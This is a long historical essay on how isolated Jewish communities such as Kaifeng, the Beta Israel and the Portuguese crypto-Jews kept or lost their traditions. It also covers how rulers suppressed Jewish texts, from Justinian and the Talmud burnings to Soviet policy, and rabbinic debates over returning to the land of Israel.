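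In March 1900, 46 Jews in Shanghai sent the Jews of Kaifeng a letter of reproach after hearing that they had just sold a scroll. The letter, which *1899 December* quotes, was in Hebrew with a Chinese translation. In The Jerusalem Post's *The Lost Jews of Kaifeng*, Shi Lei, a descendant, says that the community once had thirteen scrolls, but sold ten to Western collectors and lost the other three. His family remembered two customs that parents could pass on without reading. His great-grandfather's generation still avoided pork, and in spring they put red paint on their doorposts, in place of the blood that had once marked Passover.

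Jewish Virtual Library gives isolation as the most likely cause of the Kaifeng community's decline, but other sources suggest other causes. Hamodia, an Orthodox newspaper, begins its account in 1421, when the emperor rewarded a Jew with a Chinese name and others soon took Chinese names too. My Jewish Learning's *The Jews of Kaifeng* points to intermarriage and the wars that began in 1644. *1850–1864* adds the floods and rebellions of the mid-nineteenth century, and reports that the synagogue collapsed before 1860 and that a mosque bought its timbers.

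Nobody in Kaifeng could read Hebrew by 1851, so the later rebellions did not cause its loss. The community was still teaching its boys Hebrew in 1723, despite Chinese names, war, intermarriage and well over a century of isolation. Isolation probably mattered because if a poor community with few pupils let its teaching lapse for a generation, no Jew within reach could start it again.

### The Beta Israel

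The Beta Israel ("House of Israel") lived in hundreds of villages in the highlands of northern Ethiopia. They had no Talmud, no Hebrew and, until the nineteenth century, almost no contact with other Jews. Their scriptures were in Ge'ez, which people had long since stopped speaking. Priests learned to read it, often from Beta Israel monks, and recited the prayers in it to villagers who spoke Amharic or Tigrinya.

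The Beta Israel of Ethiopia kept the Torah's laws in their own way. They put out every fire before the Sabbath, whereas rabbinic law allows a lamp lit beforehand to keep burning. They still sacrificed a lamb at Passover. Women stayed in a separate hut during menstruation, and a person who had touched an outsider had to wash before rejoining the community. Once a year they climbed a mountain, where priests read from scripture and the people prayed for Jerusalem.

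David ibn Zimra, a leading rabbi in sixteenth-century Egypt, ruled on the status of an Ethiopian woman whom raiders had captured. He decided that her people were Jews from the lost tribe of Dan. He explained that they followed the plain meaning of scripture because they had no sages to teach them the tradition.

Historians tend to doubt the descent from Dan. Steven Kaplan and James Quirin have argued that the Beta Israel became a distinct people in Ethiopia between about the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries. Kay Kaufman Shelemay, who studied their music, traced much of their liturgy to Ethiopian Christian monks. If these scholars are right, neither the Beta Israel nor their ancestors ever had the rabbinic books, which makes them a poor example of a community cut off from other Jews. But on any account of their origins, they passed on a Judaism without the Talmud for about five hundred years.

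Several things other than scripture helped the Beta Israel remain a separate community. They had their own rulers in the Simien mountains until the 1620s, when the Christian emperor Susenyos defeated them. Afterwards many worked as smiths, potters and weavers, trades that other Ethiopians looked down on, and some neighbours believed they had the evil eye. This discouraged intermarriage on both sides. The purity rules mattered more than they would have elsewhere, because Ethiopian Christians also circumcised their sons, refused pork and honoured Saturday. Many Beta Israel still became Christians over the centuries, under pressure or to get land.

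The Beta Israel also had advantages over the Jews of Kaifeng. The Ethiopian church used Ge'ez too, so its schools and scribes kept the language in use around them. Beta Israel communities could buy biblical manuscripts from Christians and erase the Christian phrases. A village whose priest died could find another in the next valley, whereas Kaifeng had only one congregation.

Living without rabbinic law caused problems for the Beta Israel when large numbers of them reached Israel in the 1980s. The Chief Rabbinate asked them to undergo a ritual immersion before they could marry. Their priests had not followed the rabbinic rules on divorce and conversion, so the rabbis could not be sure of everyone's status. Many of the immigrants were outraged that anyone doubted they were Jews.

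### Comparing the three

| Community | What it had | What it lacked | What followed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek-speaking west | Greek Bible, synagogues, officials, food laws | Rabbinic texts in a language most people knew | Many losses; the rest adopted rabbinic Judaism in the early Middle Ages | War in 115–117, Christian emperors |
| Kaifeng | Scrolls, prayer books, synagogue | Other Jews nearby; later, anyone who could read Hebrew | Worship ended in the 19th century; a few family customs remained | Floods, poverty, intermarriage |
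| Beta Israel | Bible in Ge'ez, priests, Sabbath, purity rules | Talmud, Hebrew, contact with other Jews | Survived as a separate people into modern times | Own territory, despised trades, neighbours who read Ge'ez |

The idea that a sacred text needs trained readers fits Kaifeng and the Beta Israel well, although losing the readers may have been a symptom of Kaifeng's decline as much as a cause. A community also seems to need somewhere to find a new teacher or a new book, but that source doesn't have to be abroad. The Beta Israel managed without Jews in other countries, and a few hundred villages can provide teachers and books for each other.

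Three cases cannot establish even this much. The communities differed in size, wealth, neighbours and period as well as in their books, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the Talmud. They are also a skewed sample, because historians can study only communities that left records or descendants. The Jews of Ningbo, for example, once supplied scrolls to Kaifeng but left no account of why their own community disappeared.

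## What happened when rulers attacked the books and the practices

The Jews of Kaifeng lost their Hebrew even though no Chinese official tried to suppress it. Elsewhere, rulers deliberately attacked the texts and practices that kept Jews Jewish. A Roman emperor tried to control how Jews interpreted scripture, kings and popes burned or censored their books, inquisitors looked for forbidden customs in private homes, and the Soviet Union closed religious schools.

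### Justinian and the synagogue reading

In 553 some Jews of the Roman empire were quarrelling over whether to read scripture in the synagogue in Hebrew alone or in a Greek translation as well. They took their complaints to the emperor Justinian in Constantinople. He ruled in *Novella 146* that any congregation could read scripture in Greek, Latin or whatever language its members understood. For Greek he preferred the Septuagint, the old translation that Christians used, but he also allowed Aquila's version. He expected Jews who understood the words to find Christ in them, and he complained that where only the teachers knew Hebrew, they could "corrupt it in any way they like".

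The same law banned the *deuterosis* completely. The Greek word means "repetition", as *mishnah* does in Hebrew, and Jewish Virtual Library identifies it as the Mishnah. Stow (2023), in *Censorship*, thinks it was probably midrash, rabbinic commentary on scripture, and notes Fausto Parente's suggestion that it was a Greek translation that departed from the Septuagint. Parente's reading is hard to accept, because Justinian had just allowed Aquila's translation while acknowledging that it differed from the Septuagint. Justinian also called the *deuterosis* man-made and told Jews to read the holy words without commentaries, so he was probably attacking rabbinic teaching in general.

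Jewish leaders who used bans to stop a Greek reading faced a beating and the loss of their property. The law lists *archipherekitai* among these leaders. The word is a Greek form of an Aramaic title for the head of a rabbinic school, so some such teachers evidently had influence in the empire. The law also threatened death for Jews who denied the resurrection or the last judgment. The emperor agreed with the rabbis here, since the Mishnah holds that those who deny the resurrection have no share in the world to come.

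No surviving record shows a governor enforcing any of this. Judah ben Barzillai, a jurist in Barcelona around 1100, reported that synagogue poetry began when persecutors banned teaching and poets put the lessons into the prayers instead. Historians once connected his story with Justinian, but some of the poets seem to have worked before 553. The law had no force in Babylonia, where the Talmud was nearing completion under Persian rule. Within a century, Muslim armies had taken Palestine and Egypt from the empire. The Jews who remained in the empire eventually read scripture in Hebrew, as the party Justinian ruled against had wanted.

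### The Talmud on trial

Christian scholars in the west knew little about the Talmud until converts from Judaism described it to them. The most damaging of these converts was Nicolas Donin of La Rochelle. *Nicolas Donin, the Talmud Trial of 1240* (Capelli 2017) reconstructs his career. His community expelled him in about 1225 for rejecting the rabbis' authority. He became a Christian eleven years later and took a list of thirty-five charges against the Talmud to Pope Gregory IX. In 1239 Gregory asked the rulers of western Europe to investigate. According to *The Trial of the Talmud* (Friedman, Hoff and Chazan 2012), only Louis IX of France did so.

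The pope had ordered the books seized on a Sabbath morning and given to the friars. The trial opened in Paris in June 1240 before bishops and university scholars, with the king's mother, Blanche of Castile, presiding. Donin quoted passages, and Rabbi Yehiel of Paris had to explain them. In the Hebrew account, Donin starts with the biblical ban on offering "any of" one's children to the god Molech. Under the Talmud's reading, a man who offers all of them is exempt from the penalty, and the bishops laugh at this. Yehiel answered that the Talmud's laws bound him but that people could choose whether to believe its stories. He also argued that the book was 1,500 years old and that Saint Jerome had known it, so the Church had long tolerated it. Donin said it was only 400 years old.

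The court condemned the Talmud, and copies were burned. Capelli dates the burning to 1241, while the University of Texas' *Talmud Burning* dates it to 1242 and puts the quantity at 24 cartloads. The loss was huge because scribes had copied every volume by hand.

Historians disagree about the reason for the verdict. Jeremy Cohen argued in the 1980s that the friars had come to regard rabbinic Judaism itself as a heresy that had departed from the religion of the Bible and had no right to exist in Christian Europe. Chazan (1988), in *The Condemnation of the Talmud Reconsidered*, replied that the Church condemned specific passages. Donin did attack the Talmud's authority in his first nine charges, but none of the more than thirty texts he quotes in the Hebrew account supports them. The court's later sentence of 1248 also lists only errors, abuses, blasphemies and wickedness. Chazan has the better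 case on the verdict, although the Hebrew account is a literary work and shares only thirteen of its fifty-odd quotations with the Latin file.

It mattered whether the Talmud was heretical or only contained offensive passages, because censors could cut passages out of a book but had to suppress a heretical book entirely. In 1247 French rabbis told Pope Innocent IV that without the Talmud they could not understand the Bible or their own laws. Innocent replied that he had a duty to let Jews follow their law and could not unjustly take away the books it depended on. He told his representative in France, Odo of Châteauroux, to return whatever did no harm to Christianity. Odo objected that heretics' books also contained some truth, examined the Talmud again and condemned it again.

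Stow doubts that Innocent acted out of kindness. He thinks the pope may have wanted to keep the books available for missionaries, who were starting to use rabbinic texts as evidence for Christianity. He also believes that the Paris masters attacked the Talmud as an indirect warning about the papacy's growing body of law, which rested on papal letters rather than the Bible. This would explain why university men led the attack, but Stow himself says that nobody stated the warning explicitly.

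Innocent's compromise did little for Jews in France, where four successive kings, from Louis IX on, prohibited the Talmud. But other rulers had not joined the campaign, and copies survived. In 1342 a scribe, probably in France or Germany, copied almost the whole Babylonian Talmud into one volume, now in Munich. Meir of Rothenberg, a German rabbi, wrote an elegy about the burning, addressed to the burned Torah in the style of Judah Halevi's poem to Zion. Ashkenazi Jews still recite the elegy on the ninth of Av.

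### Rome, 1553

The next great burning grew out of a business quarrel between two Christian printers in Venice who had published rival editions of Maimonides' code. Each hired converts to denounce the other's edition to the Church. The converts went on to attack the Talmud, and in August 1553 Pope Julius III condemned it. On 9 September, the Jewish New Year, officials in Rome's Campo de' Fiori burned books seized from Jewish homes. Three days later, according to the Braginsky Collection's *Documents Concerning the Condemnation and Burning of the Talmud*, a further order extended the destruction to the whole Catholic world. Venice, the centre of Hebrew printing, obeyed in October. Jewish Virtual Library's *Burning of the Talmud* lists burnings in half a dozen other Italian cities, the last in Cremona in 1559.

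Few of the people who condemned the Talmud could read it. Stow quotes a report by three Venetian clergymen who had learned about its contents from others and garbled even the names of its parts. The scholar Johannes Reuchlin had said in 1510 that everybody criticised the Talmud but nobody had read it, himself included. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Talmud* quotes Andreas Masius, a Flemish Christian who knew Hebrew, as writing to one of the cardinals that "not one of you has ever read a single word" of the books.

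The Church spent the next forty years deciding whether to ban the Talmud or edit it. In 1564 it allowed an edition without the title "Talmud" or any insults to Christianity. A printer in Basel began printing one in 1578, which Stow describes as so mangled that it never went on sale. In 1593 Clement VIII banned the work outright. Italian rabbis, who had some of the best libraries in Europe, had to rely on digests such as al-Fasi's and on whatever copies they had hidden.

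Some books survived in fragments because people reused the parchment. *The Destruction and Preservation of Hebrew Books* (Benfatto and Lolli, 2023) reports that researchers have found more than 16,000 fragments of Hebrew manuscripts in Italy, mostly in the bindings of other books and notaries' files. Some came from volumes that people had stolen or sold instead of burning. Many others were probably ordinary waste, because printing had made old manuscripts nearly worthless.

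### What the censors changed

The Church settled on expurgation, the removal of offensive passages, for most Hebrew books other than the Talmud. Friars had tried this in Spain in the 1260s, and it became routine in sixteenth-century Italy. A censor read a book before it was printed or blacked out lines in printed copies. He looked mainly for insults to Jesus, Mary or the clergy, and for hostile remarks about gentiles that could refer to Christians. Most censors were converts from Judaism, since few other Catholics knew enough Hebrew.

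Raz-Krakotzkin, in *The Censor, the Editor, and the Text*, argues that the censors did more than suppress. Most Hebrew printing in Italy took place in Christian-owned shops, where rabbis, Christian scholars and converts prepared texts together. They had to choose among manuscripts, correct them and settle on a final version, so the censor's cuts were part of a larger process of editing. Most books lost a negligible number of passages, and the censor's approval gave Jews explicit permission to own the rest. Karo's *Shulhan Arukh* was published in Venice when Italian Jews could not legally own a Talmud.

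According to Raz-Krakotzkin, censorship also helped shape what Jews thought Judaism was. Medieval Jewish books had contained arguments against Christianity, some of them rude. The printed books presented Judaism as a religion with its own laws and beliefs, with little reference to Christianity. He thinks many Jews were already moving in that direction, and that modern Jewish historians later took the result for granted.

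Stow disagrees, because many of the converts wanted other Jews to convert and he can't see how such people could have been making room for Jewish life. His example is Antonio Costanzi, a censor in eighteenth-century Rome, who seems also to have been the priest who terrorised a young Jewish woman, Anna del Monte, while the Church held her in its house for converts. Stow is more convincing about the censors' motives, but a censor who hoped for conversions could still leave Jews with an authorised library. It is harder to judge how far the censors' influence reached. They were inconsistent, and printers in Poland and the Ottoman empire did not answer to them, although books from Venice sold in both places.

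Some of the changes lasted. Printers replaced the ordinary word for a gentile with terms for ancient idolaters, and the replacements remain in many standard editions. Ashkenazi prayer books dropped a line from *Aleinu*, the prayer that closes each service, about people who "bow to vanity and emptiness", which Christians took as an insult to Jesus. In 1703 Prussia forbade Jews to say the line and sent inspectors to listen. Some congregations have since restored it from copies and communities that had kept it. Comparing copies with separate histories had exposed scribes' mistakes in the same way.

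Censors also preserved what they removed, because they kept lists of forbidden passages. In the wrong hands, these lists became "veritable encyclopedias of heresy", as Yitzchak Schwartz explains on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*. Some publishers printed the offending passages on separate pages, which an owner could throw away if an inspector came. Tranquillo Corcos, a leader of Rome's Jews around 1700, cited Maimonides in a submission to the authorities but claimed to have found him in a Catholic scholar's bibliography. Stow thinks Corcos could fill most of the gaps in censored books from memory.

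Jews also censored themselves. In 1554 delegates from several Italian communities met at Ferrara, in one of the councils that Posen Library's *The Synod of the Italian Jewish Communities* describes. They ruled that no one should print a new Hebrew book without the approval of three rabbis and the leaders of a nearby community. The rule would help keep trouble away, and it gave rabbis a new power over authors. *Sixteenth-century jewish internal censorship of hebrew books* reports that few records of such control survive, so its effect is hard to judge.

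Stow considers a court ruling of 1621 the most serious form of censorship. The Rota, a high papal court, ordered Jews to live by the common civil law, and one canon lawyer declared Jewish law dead. Hiding a Talmud did not help a rabbi if the state refused to recognise his judgments. Decades later, Corcos was still defending Jewish rules on marriage and inheritance.

### The Inquisition and the home

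The Church tolerated Jews but not baptised people who lived as Jews. In 1391 mobs in Spain killed thousands of Jews and forced many more to accept baptism. The converts, known as *conversos*, and their descendants were legally Christian, but some kept Jewish customs. The Spanish Inquisition started work in 1480 with conversos as its main target. Portugal forced nearly all its Jews to convert in 1497 and set up its own Inquisition in 1536.

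Conversos had no legal synagogue or school, so the inquisitors concentrated on their homes. From time to time, priests read out an Edict of Faith, a list of suspicious habits that everyone had to report. It included putting on clean sheets on a Friday, wearing good clothes on Saturday, cutting the fat off meat, avoiding pork, and turning a dying person to face the wall. Servants and neighbours could recognise these signs without knowing Hebrew. The accused did not learn who had informed on them. They could lose their property before a verdict, and judges could order torture. The historian Henry Kamen estimated that the Spanish tribunals executed about 2,000 people up to 1530, most of them conversos.

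Many of the listed customs were women's work, and women became central to what survived. Renée Levine Melammed found in the trial records of Castile that mothers and grandmothers taught girls to light Sabbath lamps and prepare food for the next day. Girls could still learn much of what their grandmothers had known, even after the loss of schools deprived boys of almost everything they used to learn.

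The edicts also described what Jews did. Yerushalmi pointed out in his 1971 study of the converso physician Isaac Cardoso that Iberian conversos could learn about Judaism from Christian sources, including the edicts, sermons against Jews and the Latin Bible. For example, a family that had forgotten why its grandmother changed the sheets could hear the reason in church. It is hard to prove how often this happened, because prisoners who wanted to confess and go home had a strong incentive to repeat practices listed in the edicts.

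The same problem affects most of what historians know about secret Judaism. Benzion Netanyahu argued that most conversos were sincere Christians by 1480. The Portuguese historian António José Saraiva called the Inquisition a factory that produced Jews by forcing confessions out of merchants whose money it wanted. Their scepticism is reasonable but goes too far, because thousands of conversos openly became Jews after escaping to places such as Amsterdam and Livorno, where no inquisitor could reach them. Many others, however, left and remained Christians, and most of those who stayed had Catholic descendants.

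People who had learned Judaism from scripture alone could be shocked by how Jews practiced it. Uriel da Costa grew up Catholic in Porto and, by his own account, reasoned his way to Judaism by reading the Old Testament. After he left Portugal in the 1610s, he met Jews who lived by rabbinic rules he could not find in the Bible. He attacked the rules in print, and the Jews of Amsterdam put him under a ban.

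### Belmonte

In 1917 Samuel Schwarz, a Jewish mining engineer from Poland, visited Belmonte, a small town in the hills of eastern Portugal. A shopkeeper advised him not to buy from a competitor because the man was a Jew. When Schwarz approached the town's Jewish families, they did not believe he was Jewish, because he knew none of their prayers. He then recited the Shema in Hebrew, and an old woman recognised *Adonai* ("Lord"), the only Hebrew word the families still had.

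In 1925 Samuel Schwarz published the prayers of Portugal's crypto-Jews. The prayers were in Portuguese, and older women led them from memory. Families lit a Sabbath lamp where nobody outside could see it. They fasted on the Day of Atonement and baked unleavened bread for Passover, but they observed both a little late, apparently because inquisitors had once watched for the right dates. They had given up circumcision because it would have exposed them. The Fast of Esther, a minor fast in rabbinic practice, had become one of their most important days because Esther had also hidden her origins. They married in church and then held a ceremony of their own.

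The meaning of the customs had changed too. Many families thought that secrecy was part of the religion. They hoped to be saved through the law of Moses, a Christian idea of salvation with the law in place of Christ. About four centuries of practice without books had preserved a sense of being Jewish, a few dates and some food rules, but nothing that a rabbi would call *halakhah*. When Belmonte's Jews organised openly around 1990, rabbis required a formal conversion. Many agreed and opened a synagogue in 1996, while others kept saying their grandmothers' prayers at home.

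Belmonte was a rare exception. Portugal had left its converts mostly alone for nearly forty years before its Inquisition began, which gave them time to learn how to live in secret. Many were Jews who had left Spain in 1492 rather than convert, and these were probably the most determined. In Spain, organised secret Judaism had almost disappeared by the time the Inquisition was abolished in 1834.

### Soviet Jews

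The Soviet government attacked religious teaching in general, and in 1919 its education authorities also stopped schools from teaching Hebrew, which they regarded as the language of rabbis and Zionists. The state promoted Yiddish instead, which most Jews spoke at home, and in the early 1930s well over 100,000 children attended Yiddish schools with a Communist curriculum. These schools changed the spelling of the many Hebrew words in Yiddish so that pupils would not learn to recognise them in a Hebrew book.

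Until 1930 the Jewish sections of the Communist Party carried out much of this suppression. Many of their members had attended religious schools and knew what to attack. In 1921 they staged a public trial in Vitebsk of the traditional Jewish primary school and condemned it. A Communist parody of the Haggadah from 1923 replaced the hope for Jerusalem with hope for world revolution. Some Hasidic teachers continued in secret, and the police arrested many of them. By the end of the 1930s the state had also closed most of the Yiddish schools.

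More than 70 per cent of Soviet Jews gave Yiddish as their native language in the 1926 census, but only about 11 per cent named a Jewish language in 1989. Soviet policy was only part of the reason. Families moved to Moscow and Leningrad and chose Russian for their children's careers, and the Germans murdered more than two million Jews in Soviet territory, destroying most of the small-town communities where Yiddish and religious practice were strongest.

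The Soviet state also stopped Jews from blending in. From 1932 it issued internal passports that listed each holder's nationality, and "Jewish" counted as a nationality, like "Ukrainian". A child of two Jewish parents had to register as Jewish at sixteen, whatever his beliefs or language. Employers and universities could see the entry. It was dangerous to have in Stalin's last years, when the government shot leading Yiddish writers and accused Jewish doctors of poisoning Soviet leaders.

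The American political scientist Zvi Gitelman and two Russian colleagues studied the result by surveying about 3,300 Jews in Russia and Ukraine in 1992–93 and a similar number in 1997–98. When asked what it took to be a real Jew, people most often mentioned pride in being Jewish, defending Jewish honour and remembering the Holocaust. Very few mentioned circumcision, the food laws or keeping the Sabbath. Most felt Jewish because they were of Jewish descent and because others treated them as Jews.

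The surveys show that a Jewish identity could survive seventy years with little text or practice. They missed people who had stopped calling themselves Jews and many of the most committed Jews, who had already emigrated. Gitelman called this identity uncertain. It depended heavily on hostility and on the nationality line in the passport, which Russia dropped in 1997. Many families were also not passing it on. By the demographer Mark Tolts's figures, 58 per cent of the Jewish men who married in the Soviet Union in 1988 married women who were not Jewish, and most children of mixed couples registered under another nationality.

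### What limited past rulers

| Ruler | Could officials read the texts? | Could people or books get out? | Did the ruler want Jewish money? | Did official doctrine tolerate Judaism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justinian | Rarely | Yes, to Persia | Yes | Yes, with restrictions |
| Medieval kings and popes | Rarely, except for converts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with restrictions |
| Inquisitions | They seldom needed to | Often, despite bans on leaving | Yes, from fines and pardons | Not for baptised people |
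| Soviet Union | Yes, in the early years | Seldom before the 1970s | No | No |

No pope or emperor controlled every country where Jews lived, so a community that lost its books could usually replace them from elsewhere. Reuchlin noted in 1510 that Jews could get any book from Ottoman lands. After 1553, printers in Lublin, Kraków and Salonica produced the Talmud when Italian printers could not, and a student from Mantua could travel to study it.

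Money protected Jews less reliably. In 1236 the emperor Frederick II declared the Jews of Germany serfs of his treasury, so anyone who harmed them also harmed him. Portuguese conversos bought a general pardon in 1605 for 1.7 million cruzados, and the Inquisition released several hundred prisoners. But a ruler who owed Jews money could gain more by getting rid of them. Capelli points out that when the duke of Brittany expelled his Jews in 1240, he wiped out the large debts his father and his vassals had run up to pay for a crusade.

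Christian doctrine gave Jews a place, though a low one. Historians usually credit Augustine, who held that Jews should survive as witnesses to scripture. Stow gives more weight to Paul, who expected the Jews to convert in the end, which required them to survive until then. According to Raz-Krakotzkin, the Reformation made it awkward for Catholics to condemn the Talmud for adding human traditions to the Bible, because Protestants accused Catholics of doing the same.

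The Soviet Union had none of these restraints for most of its history, and within three generations it damaged Jewish learning more than the popes had in three centuries. The comparison is rough because the German murder of Soviet Jews contributed to the damage, but it suggests that earlier Jewish communities owed much of their survival to the weakness and divided aims of their rulers.

Killing and expulsion destroyed Jewish communities far more effectively than censorship did. Crusaders massacred Jews in Brittany, Anjou and Poitou in 1236, four years before the Talmud trial. French Jews kept up their studies through sixty years of bans on the Talmud, but France expelled them in 1306. The expulsion from Spain ended open Jewish life there for more than three centuries. Many of the exiles settled in Salonica, where they printed the books that Italy was burning. In 1943 the Germans deported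 almost all of the city's nearly 50,000 Jews, most of them to Auschwitz, and murdered more than nine in ten.

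## How the claim to return was kept, and what turned it into migration

For most of the four centuries after 1516, Salonica and Jerusalem were both in the Ottoman Empire. Jews in Salonica asked God every day to gather the exiles, but very few moved to Jerusalem, even though they could have done so without leaving the empire.

Remembering a land, claiming it and going there are different things. Many Americans remember that their ancestors came from Ireland but don't think any of it belongs to them. Jews in the diaspora believed that the land of Israel was still theirs and that God would bring them back to it, but until about 1880 only small numbers moved there. Migration then grew greatly, although most Jews were still saying the same prayers for return.

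### The three oaths

Rabbinic law first treated moving to the land of Israel as a matter between spouses. The Mishnah lets either spouse compel the household to move there, but neither may compel it to leave (Ketubot 110b, translated with the Talmud's discussion in Intellectual Diaspora, 2023). The Talmud adds that a wife who refuses to go loses the money promised in her marriage contract, and a husband who refuses must divorce his wife and pay her that money.

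Cordoni de Gmeinbauer (2021) finds no suggestion in the Mishnah that Jews ought to live in the land, and traces that idea to rabbinic works of the third and fourth centuries. This is a little too strong, given the rule about couples, but the later works are certainly more emphatic. In one of them, two rabbis set out to study in Nisibis, in northern Mesopotamia. At Sidon they remember the land of Israel, weep and tear their clothes. They declare that living in the land is equal to all the other commandments, and turn back.

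Babylonian rabbis had less reason to encourage people to leave Babylonia, since their academies needed students. When Rabbi Zeira decided to move to the land of Israel in about 300, he avoided his teacher, Rav Judah, who held that moving there from Babylonia broke a divine command. The Talmud constructs a debate between them in which Rav Judah quotes Jeremiah on what the Babylonians had carried off: "there they shall remain until the day that I recall them." Zeira answers that the verse is about the Temple's vessels.

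Rav Judah then turns to the Song of Songs, where the daughters of Jerusalem must swear not to wake love "until it please". Similar lines occur three times, and Rabbi Yosei, son of Hanina, found a different oath in each. In his reading, God made the Jews swear not to go up to the land "as a wall" and not to rebel against the nations, and made the nations swear not to oppress the Jews too much. Sefaria's translation takes "as a wall" to mean moving in a mass, and Zeira argues that individuals are therefore free to go. Zeira went himself, and in a later story he crosses a river by clinging to a rope because he cannot find a ferry.

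Commentators disagreed about what the wall meant. According to *Ketubot 111a-b* (2015), Rashi took it to mean going together by force. The Maharsha, a Polish commentator who died in 1631, took it to mean building an actual wall, which rulers would treat as rebellion.

Rav Judah also taught that living in Babylonia was like living in the land of Israel. Yet according to the same pages of the Talmud, people who live in the land have their sins forgiven, and the righteous who die elsewhere will have to travel there through tunnels before they can come back to life. The editors kept the claim to the land in full while giving Jews several reasons not to act on it yet, which was prudent after the failed revolts against Rome.

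### Was living there a duty?

Maimonides ruled that a Jew should live in the land of Israel, even in a mostly gentile town, rather than in a mostly Jewish town abroad. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Kings and Wars 5*, he lets people leave for study, marriage or trade, but they may settle abroad only because of famine or poverty. He also forbids Jews to settle in Egypt at all. He landed at Acre in 1165, stayed in the country for just over six months, then spent the rest of his life in Egypt.

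Maimonides did not count living in the land among the 613 commandments that Jewish tradition finds in the Torah. According to an encyclopedia article on My Jewish Learning, he valued the land as a means to other ends, because Jews could govern themselves there and individuals could pursue knowledge in peace. Nahmanides, the leading rabbi of thirteenth-century Catalonia, objected that Maimonides had left out a commandment. In a passage that Navon translates in *Is there a mitzva to settle the land of Israel?*, Nahmanides argued that Jews must take possession of the land and not leave it to other nations or let it lie desolate. He called this duty "binding upon every individual, even during the period of the exile".

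Many later jurists respected the duty to live in the land but found reasons to suspend it. French commentators on the Talmud stopped applying the Mishnah's rule about couples because the roads were too dangerous. A note in their commentary adds that the duty no longer held because nobody could now properly keep the many laws that apply only in the land. Joseph di Trani, a seventeenth-century rabbi, dismissed the note as a student's work. *Megilat Esther*, a sixteenth-century defence of Maimonides, held that the duty had lapsed with the exile and would return with the Messiah. It asked why the rabbis at Sidon had wept if they could have gone home, and a later rabbi, Abraham of Sochaczew, pointed out that they did go home.

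In a responsum quoted by Hirhurim (2005), Solomon Duran, in fifteenth-century Algiers, held that the oaths restrained the people as a whole but left the duty to individuals. Maimonides left the oaths out of his code, but in about 1172 he cited the verse from the Song of Songs in a letter warning the Jews of Yemen against a man who claimed to be the Messiah's herald. Navon thinks the oaths were never law. They still gave rabbis a respectable argument against any mass movement.

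### Judah Halevi sails

Judah Halevi, the Spanish poet who addressed an elegy to Zion, was unusually troubled by the gap between what Jews prayed for and what they did. He was a successful doctor with friends at court. In his last few years he wrote the *Kuzari*, a dialogue in which a rabbi explains Judaism to the king of the Khazars, a people north of the Caucasus whose rulers are said to have converted to Judaism.

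The rabbi tells the king that the land of Israel is better suited to prophecy than any other, as some hills are better suited to vines, and quotes the Talmud's praise of it. The king then asks why the rabbi does not live there. In the Hebrew text of Sefaria's *The Kuzari, Annotated*, the king says that bowing towards the land must be either flattery or a meaningless habit. The rabbi replies, "You have shamed me, king of the Khazars." He admits that most of the exiles stayed in Babylonia when Persia let them return, because they did not want to leave their homes and affairs. He compares the prayers for Zion to the chirping of a starling, because Jews say the words without thinking about them.

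At the end of the book the rabbi leaves for the land of Israel, and the king, who has become a Jew, tries to talk him out of it. Krinis, in *Judah Halevi*, reads the king's objections as those of Halevi's own circle, who declined to go with him. Letters from the Cairo Geniza show that Halevi reached Egypt in September 1140, stayed for eight months with admirers in Alexandria and Cairo, and sailed in May 1141. He died that summer, apparently in the land of Israel. Poetry and law were therefore enough to make at least one man migrate, though his friends, who knew the same prayers and Talmud, stayed in Spain.

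### The few who went, and the many who packed

Some Jews had never left, and Jewish communities remained in Galilee through Byzantine, Muslim and crusader rule, though at times they were tiny. Nahmanides had to leave Spain after defending Judaism in a public disputation, and in 1267 he reached Jerusalem, which Mongol raiders had ruined a few years earlier. He wrote to his son that he found only two Jewish residents, brothers who worked as dyers, and that up to ten men met in their house to pray on the Sabbath.

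The largest revival before modern times took place at Safed in Galilee after the Ottoman conquest. Exiles from Spain settled there for its textile trade and the sultan's protection, as well as its holiness. Ottoman tax registers list about 230 Jewish households in 1525–26 and more than 900 some forty years later. Karo wrote the *Shulhan Arukh* there. In 1538 Jacob Berab, another Safed rabbi, tried to revive the ordination of judges, which might have led to a new high court. The attempt failed after the leading rabbi of Jerusalem refused to accept it. By about 1800, on a common estimate, some 7,000 of Palestine's roughly 275,000 people were Jews. Many of them lived on charity from abroad, which let Jews in Amsterdam or Vilna take part in the settlement without going.

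Far more people prepared to go when they believed that the Messiah had come. In 1665 a young scholar, Nathan of Gaza, announced that Sabbatai Zevi, a Jew from Smyrna, was the Messiah. Jewish letters and merchants' reports carried the news as far as Yemen and Amsterdam. People sold houses and stopped trading. Glückel of Hameln, a businesswoman who wrote her memoirs in Yiddish, recalled that her father-in-law sent two casks of linen and dried food to Hamburg for the voyage to the Holy Land. In 1666 Sabbatai told his followers to celebrate the ninth of Av as a festival instead of fasting. That September the sultan's council made him choose between Islam and death, and he became a Muslim.

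This is the best evidence that ordinary Jews meant what they prayed. Once they believed the condition in the prayers had been met, many were ready to move within months. It also left rabbis much more suspicious of anyone who wanted to hurry the redemption. Judah the Hasid, a Polish preacher, led several hundred people to Jerusalem in 1700 and died within days of arriving. His followers fell into debt, and in 1720 their creditors burned down their synagogue.

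### Diaspora as a home

Jews lived for a long time with a claim to return that they did not act on, and perhaps the waiting was itself the purpose. The American brothers Jonathan and Daniel Boyarin, an anthropologist and a scholar of the Talmud, argue something close to this in *Diaspora and Jewish Identity* (1993). They write that the rabbis still valued the land but renounced it until the final redemption. They think the rabbis were right, because customs that protect a minority become oppressive when the same group rules: "Particularism plus power yields tribal warfare or fascism." In the diaspora, for example, Jews looked after their own poor and sick because nobody else would, but a state that favours one people in this way seriously harms the others.

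They therefore call Zionism, the movement for a Jewish national home in Palestine, a subversion of Jewish culture, except as an emergency rescue. They propose diaspora as a model for other peoples too, and want Israel to repeal the Law of Return, which gives Jews the right to immigrate. They also point out that the Israelites in the Bible never claim to have originated in the land, because Abraham comes to it from somewhere else.

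Daniel Boyarin's *A Traveling Homeland* (2015) argues that the Babylonian Talmud, rather than the land, is the Jews' homeland. According to Penn Press' summary, they carry it with them in communities built around studying it. A diaspora in this sense is a people who share in both a local culture and one common to communities elsewhere, and it requires neither a lost country nor a trauma. According to Jewish Currents' *Two Paths for Diasporism*, Boyarin has since argued that Jews should remain a nation while committing themselves to justice for everyone.

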